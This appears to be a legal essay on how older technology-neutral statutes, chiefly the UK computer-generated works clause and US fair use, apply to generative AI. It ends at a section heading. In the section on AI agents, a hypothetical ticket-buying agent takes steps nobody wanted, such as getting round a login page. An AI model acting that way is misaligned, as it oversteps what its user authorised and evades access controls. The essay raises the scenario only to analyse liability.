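# How older technology-neutral statutes have fared against frontier AI

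## What technology-neutral drafting means and how to judge a statute's performance

Technology-neutral drafting means writing a legal rule in terms of conduct, effects or duties, without tying it to a particular technology. A ban on deceptive selling is technology-neutral because it covers both a false newspaper advertisement and a false claim from a chatbot. A technology-specific rule names or defines the technology it governs, such as a law requiring a certain type of brake on railway carriages. Most modern statutes that touch on computers mix the two.

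The difference now matters a good deal for artificial intelligence (AI). Courts and regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now apply to AI laws that legislators wrote between the 1970s and the 2010s with databases, web hosts, hackers and online shops in mind. The systems at issue are generative models, which produce new text, images, sound or code from patterns they learned in training, and AI agents, which take actions on computers, such as browsing, buying or running code, in pursuit of a goal. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier AI. Nobody drafting a computer crime law in 1986 was thinking of such systems, so the outcome often depends on the drafters' choice of words.

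### How a court applies an old statute to a new thing

A judge starts with the statute's words and gives each term its ordinary meaning, the sense a competent speaker would give it in that context, unless the statute defines it. This often settles whether the statute covers a new technology. Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), a study of how law copes with technological change, retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he found no law of churns, although the ordinary law covered them. Similarly, a car with electric windows is still a vehicle, even though most traffic rules are older than electric windows.

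Lawyers often illustrate the hard cases at the edges of a word's meaning with a rule against vehicles in the park. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart observed that "vehicle" has a core of certainty (working cars) and a penumbra of doubt (bicycles, roller skates, toy cars), and a careful drafter can shrink the penumbra by adding a definition. Another philosopher, Friedrich Waismann, described a kind of doubt that is harder to remove. However carefully someone defines a word, something nobody imagined may later appear that the definition does not clearly include or exclude. Bennett Moses puts the doubt that unforeseen technology creates in this second kind, outside the drafter's control. Technology can also make a word ambiguous. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, but afterwards these could be two different women, and "mother" could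 mean either. Bennett Moses noticed a similar ambiguity in the word "author" once computers began to generate works.

When a statute's wording allows more than one reading, courts consider what the legislature was trying to achieve. The Dutch Supreme Court did so when it had to decide whether a person can steal electricity. According to the Tilburg law professor Ronald Leenes, the court reasoned that the theft provision existed to protect an owner's assets, and that assets have some independent existence and some value, and can be controlled, transferred and accumulated. Electricity fits that description, so the court concluded that the provision protected it.

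British courts presume that a statute is "always speaking". As Tax Journal's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* explains, this means a court should read it in the light of changes since its enactment, even those nobody could reasonably have foreseen at the time. The English High Court has already applied this presumption in an AI case, between the picture agency Getty Images and the AI developer Stability AI. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that Stability argued an "article" in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 had to be a tangible object. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the judge rejected this argument and relied on the always-speaking principle to hold that an electronic copy in the cloud can be an article too.

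The presumption has limits, as a UK tax case shows. UK law sets the rate of value added tax (VAT) on "newspapers" at zero, in wording that dates from 1972. In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners* (2023), the publisher of The Times argued that the word had come to cover editions for tablets, phones and the web. The UK Supreme Court found the argument attractive but rejected it. Printed newspapers are goods and digital editions are services, a difference the court called "one of kind, not merely degree". EU law, which still governed the dispute, also required courts to read VAT exemptions strictly and barred member states from adding to the zero rates they had in force at the end of 1975. An always-speaking statute can therefore cover a new form of an old thing, but a court may decide that the new thing is different in kind or that another law prevents the extension.

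In criminal cases, American courts also apply the rule of lenity. If a statute is still ambiguous after the court has used its other tools, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. The usual reasons are that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime, and that creating crimes is a job for legislatures. A court that took lenity seriously would have found the Dutch electricity case much harder. The constitutional vagueness doctrine is related but more drastic, because courts use it to strike a statute down instead of narrowing it. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes the US Supreme Court's 1926 statement that a law violates due process if it is so vague that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

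### Neutral in what sense

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, draw roughly the usual distinction, in which technology-neutral regulation governs activities and consequences while technology-specific regulation governs technical implementations. Policy documents draw it less clearly. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that people who call for neutrality use the word in "divergent senses". At least three of the senses in use need to be distinguished.

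One sense of technology neutrality is equal treatment, meaning that the law should not favour one technology over a rival that does the same job. This sense comes largely from telecoms, where, as Kamecke and Koerber (2008) explain, the EU framework forbids regulators to impose a particular type of technology because the market should decide which ones succeed. Equal treatment sometimes requires specific wording. Bennett Moses gives the example of junk faxes and junk email, which differ in cost, so a stricter rule for faxes is arguably the even-handed one.

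In another sense, a technology-neutral law specifies a result and leaves the means open. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, equate this with the older idea of a performance standard, as opposed to a design standard that prescribes the equipment. Bennett Moses uses the example of car brakes. A legislator could require anti-lock brakes on every car, or could require every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, which leaves the choice of brake to the manufacturer. Taken to its extreme, this approach would produce a law requiring everyone to act so as to preserve human life, which would be perfectly neutral but would not change how cars are designed.

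The third sense, durability, means that the law should keep working as technology changes, and it matters most when an old statute is applied to AI. *Is There a There There*, a 2001 paper on internet jurisdiction, used the term this way for legal tests that rest on core principles and do not depend on a particular state of technology. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) finds the slogan useful to legislators in this sense and treats it as a matter of degree. In his view, legislators should write in terms general enough for the law to outlast specific technologies, but specific enough for people to know what it requires today.

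A law can be neutral in one sense but not in another. The stopping-distance rule applies equally to all existing types of brake. Bennett Moses also gives the example of an imaginary car that brakes badly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The rule would still ban that car.

Neutrality is also easy to confuse with the distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves it to later judgment. The stopping-distance requirement is a neutral rule. Wang and colleagues sketch a technology-specific standard, a law requiring language models to have output filters that achieve some goal such as fairness. They expect such laws to be rare, since legislators usually name a technology to make a law easy to administer.

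The distinction helps explain why laws cover too much or too little. A law is over-inclusive when it covers conduct outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct within its purpose. If the park rule is meant to keep the park quiet, it is over-inclusive if it bans a silent car and under-inclusive if it allows a noisy machine that hovers above the grass. Wang and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, these errors arise because a law is rule-like, and only indirectly because it names a technology. In practice, the two features often occur together. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, and wrote it for digital tape, the medium of the time. Bennett Moses records that the compensation did not extend to copying once it moved to the internet.

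### Where the statutes sit

*Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* treats neutrality as a range of choices, one of which is how abstract or concrete to make a law. On that scale, the laws that now matter most for AI rank roughly as follows, from neutral to specific.

| Law | Terms that set its scope | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | Neutral |
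| US fair use (Copyright Act of 1976) | Purpose of the use, nature of the work, amount taken, effect on the market | Neutral |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) | Processing of personal data | Mostly neutral |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986), UK Computer Misuse Act (1990) | Access to a computer | Partly neutral |
| US electronic contracting statutes (1999 and 2000) | Electronic records, electronic agents | Partly neutral |
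| Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) | Interactive computer services | Partly neutral |
| EU hosting exemptions (2000, re-enacted 2022) | Services that store users' information | Partly neutral |
| UK clause on computer-generated works (1988) | Works that a computer generates with no human author | Partly neutral |
| UK and EU text and data mining exceptions (2014 and 2019) | Automated analysis of protected works | Fairly specific |
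| EU AI Act (2024) | AI systems, general-purpose AI models, computing power used in training | Specific |

The laws in the middle of the table are only partly technology-neutral, though people often call them neutral. The UK clause on computer-generated works names computers but no particular kind of computer or program, so lawyers can argue that it covers a generative model its drafters never pictured. Section 230 is a liability shield, a provision that protects an online service from responsibility for material that others supply. It names a type of service but does not specify how that service works.

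Even the GDPR is more tied to technology than its reputation suggests. Almada points out in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law in which the EU re-enacted its hosting exemptions, both invoke technology neutrality by name. But data protection law began in the early 1970s, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that it was a legal response to the then-new practice of large bureaucracies processing personal data by machine.

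Although the AI Act names AI in its title, *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) describes the Act's definition of an AI system as technology-neutral. The description has some merit, because the definition depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and it covers old rule-based programs as well as language models. The Act singles out AI from other technologies but is neutral among AI techniques. However, its presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk is clearly technology-specific.

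### Four tests

A law's neutrality does not determine whether it works. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs to respond to new technology at all, a claim that can only be checked statute by statute. The four tests used here correspond loosely to the problems that Bennett Moses lists: a need for special laws, uncertainty, poor targeting and obsolescence. The dispute over digital newspapers shows how each test works, although it did not involve AI.

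Reach is whether the statute's words cover the conduct at all. The words at issue did not cover digital editions, so the tax authority could charge VAT on them at the standard rate.

A statute is predictable if a company or user could tell in advance how it would apply. News Corp could not have done so with any confidence. A tribunal ruled against it in 2018, a higher tribunal ruled for it in 2019, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2021, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2023, more than twelve years after the first of the disputed sales. EU law in principle requires more predictability than this, and Schuett cites the Court of Justice's requirement that people be able to know "precisely" the extent of their obligations.

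Fit with purpose is whether the result serves the legislature's aim in passing the statute. The first tribunal found that the zero rate existed to promote literacy, the spread of knowledge and informed public debate, and that readers regarded the digital editions as fundamentally the same as the printed ones. Measured against that aim, the statute was under-inclusive. The outcome did suit the EU's aim of keeping VAT exemptions few and narrow, so anyone judging fit has to specify whose purpose they are using.

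One measure of a statute's performance is the need for amendment, meaning whether legislators had to change it, or proposed to, because of the new technology. The EU changed its VAT rules in 2018 to allow a zero rate for electronic newspapers, and the UK government then extended its zero rate to them from 1 May 2020. An amendment does not always mean that the old wording failed to cover the new technology. In 1970 the drafters of the US federal rules on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, added computer data to a list that already included "documents", apparently because they thought it too uncertain whether that word covered such data.

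### What generative models and agents do that earlier software did not

Earlier software mostly stored, moved or displayed text that a person had written, or filled in a template that a person had designed. Earlier machine learning was narrower still. Developers trained a system on one task, such as predicting who would repay a loan, and tested it on that task. Developers train a language model to predict missing or following words across an enormous body of text. Wang and colleagues explain that this training builds an internal representation of language that serves a wide range of tasks for which nobody trained the model. When a user asks a question, the model composes an answer piece by piece. No person wrote that answer, its sentences may be new, and the developer could not ordinarily have predicted it. Some of this output is false but unusually convincing, with invented names, fake quotations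 and sources that do not exist. The programmer Robyn Speer, whom Ludvigsen quotes, described the resulting web text as "written by no one to communicate nothing". That is too harsh on much of it, but "written by no one" identifies the legal difficulty, because copyright law is built around an author and a liability shield for material from others depends on another person having supplied it.

An AI agent puts such a model in a loop. Suppose a user asks for a train ticket to Leeds on Friday for under £40. The model processes the request and the contents of the screen and produces a next step, such as opening a page, filling in a box or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which produces another step, until the agent has bought the ticket or stops. Older ticket-buying programs also ran unattended, but they followed steps that a programmer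 had written. An agent's developer trained a general model with no particular journey in mind, and the user specified only the goal. The agent may therefore take steps that neither of them wanted, such as accepting travel insurance or getting round a login page. Wang and colleagues observe that foreseeability limits liability in most areas of law, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Many offences and some civil claims also have a mental element, the knowledge or intention that a prosecutor or claimant must prove, but possibly no human knew that the agent would get round the login page.

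## Copyright clauses for computer-generated works

The person who creates a work is ordinarily the first owner of its copyright, so it is unclear who, if anyone, owns a picture that a generative model produces without a human author. In 1988 the UK Parliament addressed this problem by naming an owner for computer-generated works that have no human author. A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* describes the UK as one of the few countries with specific rules on the subject. The United States and China have none, and their courts apply the general requirement of authorship.

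### The text

Section 178 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of any such literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work. Under section 12(7), the copyright expires 50 years after the end of the calendar year in which the work was made, whereas ordinary copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death.

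The substitute author also gets no moral rights, according to Authors Alliance's *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025). For other authors, these include the right to be named and the right to object to derogatory treatment of the work.

Section 9(3) only identifies the author of a computer-generated work, while section 1 determines whether copyright exists. Much of the trouble with section 9(3) comes from section 1's requirement that literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works be "original", which has no exception for computer-generated works.

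### What Parliament had in view

The UK's clause on computer-generated works was meant for AI. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Lord Young of Graffham, the trade and industry secretary, who told the House of Lords in November 1987 that no earlier copyright legislation anywhere "attempts to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence". He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems with confidence. The clause was intended to cover statistical data, weather maps and the results of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. These were valuable and expensive to produce, and it was not clear that copyright covered them.

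English law could already identify an author in simpler cases. In 1985 the High Court held that the programmer was the author of grids of letters that a computer had produced for a newspaper competition, and that the computer was a tool, no more the author than a pen would be. The 1988 clause was meant for works where a court treated the computer as a tool and still could not find a human author.

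The debates contain two remarks that matter more now than they did then. In November 1988 Lord Young asked the Lords to strike the word "a" from the phrase "generated by a computer", because, as Hansard (1988), the official record of debates, shows, it should not matter whether one computer is used or several. That small change suits a model running across a data centre rather well. (The government's 2026 report still quotes the definition with the "a" in it.)

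Lord Beaverbrook made the other remark, about the amendment that removed moral rights from computer-generated works. He argued that moral rights reflect the personal nature of creative effort, and that the person who makes the arrangements for such a work "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". Hansard's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill* records no discussion of this point, and the Lords agreed to the amendment at once. His observation was a sensible reason to withhold moral rights, but two decades later, under the European test of originality, it also became a reason to doubt that the work has any copyright.

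### Who makes "the arrangements necessary"

Parliament did not define "arrangements". The word also appears in film copyright, where the producer is the person who makes the arrangements necessary for the film, and courts tend to look at who organised the project and who paid for it. A film usually has an identifiable production company, but several parties who have never met may each have a claim to have made the arrangements for a picture from an image generator.

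The leading case on the clause is *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), in which Nova sued the makers of two rival games for copying Pocket Money, its coin-operated pool video game for pubs. Mr Justice Kitchin had to identify which works Nova owned before deciding whether the defendants had copied them. David Jones of Nova had designed the game and drawn the table, balls and cue as image files. During play, the program selected and layered these files, so each frame on screen was a composite that Jones had not assembled himself.

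Kitchin held that it made no difference whether Jones or the program had created the frames. If the program had, section 9(3) applied, and Jones had made the arrangements because he "devised the appearance of the various elements of the game", worked out the rules and logic that generated each frame, and wrote the code. The judge also considered the player, whose turn of the knob and timing of the shot affected what appeared, but found that he had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had arranged nothing.

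This case shows the clause at its best, because Kitchin could leave open whether a person or a program had made the frames. Both answers led to the same owner. The case is weak authority for anything else. The defendants did not dispute that the frames were artistic works, so Kitchin dealt with the subject briefly and assumed that Jones had done all the creative work. Nova still lost, because the rival games looked and played differently, as Out-Law News' *Pool games did not infringe the game that inspired them, says court* (2006) reported, and the features they shared with Pocket Money did not form a substantial part of it. When Nova appealed, the Court of Appeal did not address section 9(3).

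English courts had considered the clause on only one occasion other than *THJ Systems v Sheridan*, according to the IPKat's *Generative AI, originality, and the potential role of contract* (2024). Andrew Mitchell had written a program that turned market data into charts for options traders, and he fell out with Daniel Sheridan, a trading mentor who used it in his business. Both men claimed the charts under section 9(3). Mitchell relied on having written the software. Sheridan argued that the user made the necessary arrangements by choosing which option to plot and over what period. City Law Forum's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works (CGW) in THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2024) notes that the agreed list of issues for trial directly raised the section 9(3) question.

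The judge decided for Mitchell, finding that the images were mainly the product of his algorithms. But the reasons the Court of Appeal later quoted in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023) rest on Mitchell's skill and labour and do not mention section 9(3). By the time of the appeal, Sheridan accepted that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original. The only dispute in which a developer and a user disagreed over the clause therefore ended without a ruling on how to choose between them.

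### Originality without an author

The Court of Appeal's decision created a further problem for section 9(3). In 1988 an English work was original if its author had put enough skill and labour into it and had not copied it. A company that built a system for drawing weather maps could plausibly meet that test. In 2009 the EU Court of Justice held in *Infopaq*, a Danish case about eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles, that a work is original only if it is "its author's own intellectual creation". Later rulings added that the author must make free and creative choices that give the work a personal touch, and that a work fails the test where technical considerations or rules leave no room for such choices.

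Lord Justice Arnold applied that test in *THJ* and held that the trial judge had been wrong to use the skill and labour test, which Kitchin had used in *Nova*. UK courts must still read the 1988 Act, so far as possible, in line with the EU directive as the Court of Justice had interpreted it by the end of 2020. Dorsey & Whitney's *What Makes an AI Generated Work "Original"?* (2025) treats the decision as settling that the old common-law test no longer applies. Mitchell's charts passed the stricter test because he had made a few visual choices about their layout. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs* (2023) notes that the charts were not purely computer-generated works.

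A truly computer-generated work is in a much worse position, because by definition it has no human author, yet to be original it must express an author's personal choices. Mitchell's pleadings had this problem. He claimed both that the charts were his intellectual creation and that he was their author under section 9(3), but if they were his intellectual creation, they had a human author and the clause did not apply.

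Goold's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (2021) examined how section 9(3) fits with the originality requirement before *THJ* reached the Court of Appeal. A court has a few options, none comfortable. It could treat section 9(3) as an implied exception and require less than personal creativity, perhaps only that the output is not a copy. This would give the clause some effect, but the Act contains no express exception, and *Nova* did not settle whether an implied one exists, because Kitchin was applying the older test. The court could instead look for creative choices in the arrangements, but someone whose choices make the work original looks very much like its human author, which takes the work outside section 178. Or it could accept that the clause now protects nothing.

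The government thinks the last result is unlikely because Parliament clearly intended the provision to have some effect. That prediction seems right, since courts are reluctant to interpret a section of an Act in a way that leaves it with no effect. But the government also concedes that, without case law, it is unclear what an original work with no human author would look like.

### One picture, three claimants

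Suppose Priya, who runs a café in Bristol, opens an illustration app and types "lighthouse in a storm, old railway poster style". The small company that owns the app sends her words to an image model that a different company trained. Priya gets a poster a few seconds later and puts it in her window, and a shop down the road starts selling mugs with the image on them.

The poster is an artistic work, since the Act protects drawings whatever their artistic quality. Priya chose the subject and a style, but these are close to bare ideas, which copyright does not protect. The model determined the angle of the tower, the shape of the waves and the colours. If she had repainted the sky herself and rearranged the composition, she would have a good claim to ordinary copyright in what she contributed. Because she only wrote an eight-word prompt and did no editing, a court would probably find that she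 was not the author in the usual sense, and would move on to section 9(3).

Priya argues under the clause that the image would not exist without her request. The government partly agrees, stating in its report that where a general-purpose AI responds to a prompt, the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt". It cites no decision for this, and *Nova* is a problem for her. The player of Pocket Money, the game in that case, also started the machine and influenced each image, but the court did not treat the player as the author. She can answer that Jones had already drawn every ball and cue the player saw, whereas nobody had drawn her lighthouse.

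The model's developer would rely on the holding in *Nova* that Jones, who wrote the game's program, made the arrangements necessary to create its images. The developer likewise wrote the system and determined how it generates images. But Jones had also devised the particular elements that appeared on the screen, which the developer of an image model does not do. The argument would also give one company the copyright in every authorless picture that anyone makes with its model, which a court would surely hesitate to accept.

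The company behind the app has a claim that resembles a film producer's. It chose the model, paid for the computing, and may have added hidden instructions to Priya's prompt before passing it on. These are "arrangements" in the ordinary sense, but the clause leaves open whether they are arrangements for creating this work or only for running a service. The Act might also allow more than one of the three to share authorship, as Sheridan argued in the alternative when he claimed to be at least a co-owner of the charts.

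In practice, contracts settle much of this. Terms of service commonly give the user whatever rights the provider has, and OpenAI told the government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". If Priya, the app company and the developer all agree that she owns the poster, they have no dispute. But the mug seller is not bound by any of these contracts and can still argue that the poster has no copyright. All three claimants would have the same trouble answering that argument, because none of them made the creative choices that originality requires.

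If Priya made the poster in December 2026 and section 9(3) gives her the copyright, it lasts until the end of 2076. If a court instead finds that she is an ordinary author and she dies in 2070, the copyright lasts until the end of 2140. If the poster is not original, the mug seller was free to copy it from the first day.

### The proposal to remove the clause

The government asked the public whether to leave section 9(3) unchanged, clarify it, or remove it. The question was part of a consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and dealt mainly with training AI models. The government preferred removal unless the responses showed that the protection was beneficial.

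The consultation received 11,520 responses, and fewer than half of them answered the questions about computer-generated works. Of the online respondents who did, 78% opposed keeping the current protection. Among those who answered a separate question on legal clarity, 87% thought the legislation would benefit from being clearer. Many individuals feared that copyright in AI output would help it flood the market and devalue human work. The AI companies mostly did not defend the clause, and some expected its removal not to affect them.

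These percentages are weak evidence about the clause itself. Respondents were self-selected, most represented rights holders and the creative industries, and many used or adapted template letters. Many objected to AI output in general. The answers were also more mixed than the headline figure suggests. Of the roughly one third of respondents who answered a question on how removal would affect their own organisation, 41% expected a negative effect, most commonly because removal would cause confusion and reform might be better. Some of those who wanted reform suggested treating AI output like a sound recording, where copyright rewards investment and requires no creativity, or cutting the term to between two and ten years.

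The government saw "minimal evidence" that anyone actively relies on the protection or that it has a significant economic effect, and the figures respondents supplied were often speculative. Some use may have gone unnoticed. UK copyright arises without registration, so there is no register of these works to count, and a company that licenses its AI images may never need to specify which section protects them. But if businesses depended heavily on the right, more people would probably have defended it.

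The government also doubted the original rationale. AI output was costly to produce in the 1980s and is now very cheap, so there is less reason to reward people for producing it. The database right of the 1990s also probably covers compilations such as weather data. In its March 2026 report, the government therefore proposed to remove the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while continuing to monitor its use. The chapter contains no draft clause or date, so the government has stated an intention but put off the decision.

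Removing the clause would leave some protection in place. A song made wholly by AI would lose protection for its melody and lyrics, but the recording would keep its own copyright, just as a recording of birdsong does. Films would also keep their copyright. Pictures and text would lose the most because they have no equivalent separate copyright.

### The same clause abroad

Several countries with legal systems related to the UK's adopted similar clauses. New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994, Hong Kong's Copyright Ordinance of 1997 and Ireland's Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 all use the wording about the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work. South Africa added it to its 1978 Act in 1992. Ireland's term is longer than the UK's, at 70 years from the date the work first lawfully becomes available to the public. India's 1994 version instead names the person "who causes the work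 to be created". The difference might matter, because that phrase fits someone typing a prompt better than "arrangements" does.

Copyright clauses for computer-generated works have rarely been used. The UK government describes the legislation in India, New Zealand and Hong Kong as largely untested in the courts. It puts Singapore in the same group, which is questionable because Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2011 that a literary work needs a human author.

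A case in India suggests that the wording has given little guidance. In 2020 the Indian copyright office registered the picture *Suryast* with an AI program, RAGHAV, as co-author alongside its owner, the lawyer Ankit Sahni. This was odd, because the Indian clause is meant to name a person in place of the machine, and in 2021 the office issued a notice withdrawing the registration. Hong Kong's government, by contrast, reviewed its clause in 2024 and proposed to keep it, partly because it thought the wording flexible enough for generative AI. Ireland's position is the most awkward because, as an EU member state, it must still follow the Court of Justice on originality and cannot lower that standard for authors' works by itself, whereas the UK Parliament now could.

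### Countries without a clause

The clearest ruling on a work with no human author comes from the United States. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025.

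The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so in Thaler v. Perlmutter the D.C. Circuit looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to a surviving spouse and children, and requires a signature to transfer. A machine does not live or die, have a family or sign documents. The court concluded that the statute requires a human being to create the work in the first instance. It did not decide whether Thaler could have claimed authorship for building and running the machine, because he had waived that argument at the Copyright Office. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

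Thaler would have started in a much better position under the UK clause. He built and ran the system, and no rival claimed to have made the arrangements, so he is the clear candidate for author under section 9(3). He would then have had to show that the picture was original, and it is uncertain whether he would have succeeded. US law is less favourable to him but much easier to predict.

The outcome is harder to predict when a person contributes more to the work. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts by his account, and won a prize with it at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in 2024. His case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, raised an issue that Thaler had waived, whether someone who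 directs a model through prompts is the author of the result.

In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone generally do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. It does accept creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and substantial human changes to it, as authorship. According to the UK government, the Office has registered hundreds of works containing some AI-generated material. Applicants must disclose any such material that is more than trivial and describe the human contribution.

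Chinese courts have been more willing to treat the person who writes the prompts as the author. In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected a portrait that Li Yunkai had made with an image generator and that Liu Yuanchun had reused online, reasoning that Li had determined details of the image through his prompts. In a later case, a claimant who had generated an image and then edited it with ordinary software won compensation from two businesses that had used it. Other claimants have lost. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect AI images of a butterfly-shaped chair when the images' creator could not produce records showing how creative choices had led to the final pictures.

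The general requirement of authorship has therefore led to different results. Li succeeded in Beijing with fewer prompts than Allen had used when the US Copyright Office refused to register his work. Both systems require claimants to show a human contribution to the expression in the work, and a claimant can prepare for that by keeping drafts and recording edits.

A UK claimant faces that inquiry too. Section 9(3) applies only where there is no human author, so a court has to decide how much Priya or Allen contributed before applying the clause. If they contributed enough, the claimant has ordinary copyright and does not need the clause. If they did not, an American court stops there, while an English court goes on to ask who made the arrangements and how the result can be original. The clause lets a court skip the question of human contribution only where, as in *Nova*, the same person wins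 on either view. That was normal in 1988, when whoever wrote the program usually determined its output. With a general-purpose model, the developer, the operator and the user are usually different people, and none of them determines the picture.

### Results on the four tests

The phrase "generated by computer" still clearly covers the output of a modern image model. However, the originality requirement may deny copyright to everything the definition covers. That problem came from a change in European copyright doctrine, and it would have arisen even if generative models had never been invented.

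It is hard to predict how these clauses will apply. After nearly four decades, users still cannot find a ruling on whether a prompt counts as an arrangement, and the best official guidance is one sentence in a report that also recommends repeal. The American rule for wholly machine-made works is harsher but predictable enough for businesses to plan for.

It is harder to judge whether section 9(3) has served its purpose. Parliament wanted people to invest in AI with confidence, but they can have little confidence in a right that may not exist and whose owner is uncertain. The UK government notes that the United States and China attract more AI investment without a similar clause. This is weak evidence, since both countries have many other advantages, but it is hard to find an investment that depended on section 9(3).

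The government has proposed deleting the clause because it doubts that the protection is worth having. Old statutes are usually amended because their wording doesn't cover a new technology, but this clause already covers it.

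## Copyright exceptions applied to AI training

To train a model, a developer has to copy a great many existing works, and other people own the copyright in most of them. The developer therefore needs either the owners' permission or an exception to copyright. US law has an open standard, fair use, which a court applies after the copying. UK and EU law have closed rules, which list the permitted purposes and attach conditions. All of these laws predate the models now in dispute, so training is a good test of how well each kind of drafting applies to new technology, although the legal systems also differ in other ways.

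### Where the copies are

A developer first collects material. It may run a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. It may also buy and scan books, or download them from shadow libraries, which are large pirate collections. The UK Government says a frontier model needs billions of inputs. The developer then removes duplicates and junk, and converts text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. These steps leave complete copies on the developer's disks.

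During training, a computer loads the tokens in batches, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Software compares each prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training requires copies of the tokens in the computer's memory, but these copies are temporary.

A trained model consists of its parameters and does not include the training files, and nobody can recover most of the training text from it. But if a text appeared in the data many times, as the lyrics of a popular song do, the model may reproduce it almost word for word. Engineers call this memorisation, and judges disagree about whether a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it.

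An output is also a copy if it matches a protected work closely enough. Some chatbots make further copies by fetching web pages while answering a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This copying is separate from training.

| Exception | Who may copy | Permitted purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fair use, section 107 (1976) | Anyone | Any | A court weighs four factors |
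| UK section 29A (2014) | Anyone with lawful access | Computational analysis for non-commercial research | Credit the source where possible |
| EU Article 3 (2019) | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Text and data mining for scientific research | Lawful access |
| EU Article 4 (2019) | Anyone with lawful access | Text and data mining for any purpose | The owner has not opted out |

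### Fair use in the American courts

Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 gives examples of fair use, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and requires courts to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that part was
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value

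The section assigns no weights to the factors. Since a 1994 Supreme Court case about a rap parody, much of the argument over purpose has concerned whether a use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied the fair use factors to generative models within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup assessed these acts separately. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because it only replaced a paper copy with a more convenient digital one. Keeping pirated books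 in a permanent central library was not fair use, even though Anthropic used some of them for training.

Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The case covered nearly half a million books, and US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the approval of the settlement to July 2026 and treats the sum as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The benchmark is misleading because Alsup had already held that the training was lawful, and the authors' remaining claim concerned the pirated copies. The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

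In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim, but he thought that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. The plaintiffs lost because they had hardly any evidence of the kind of market harm he considered most important. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that the two June decisions each addressed a distinct use on its own record, leaving later cases to depend on their own facts.

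### The disagreement over market harm

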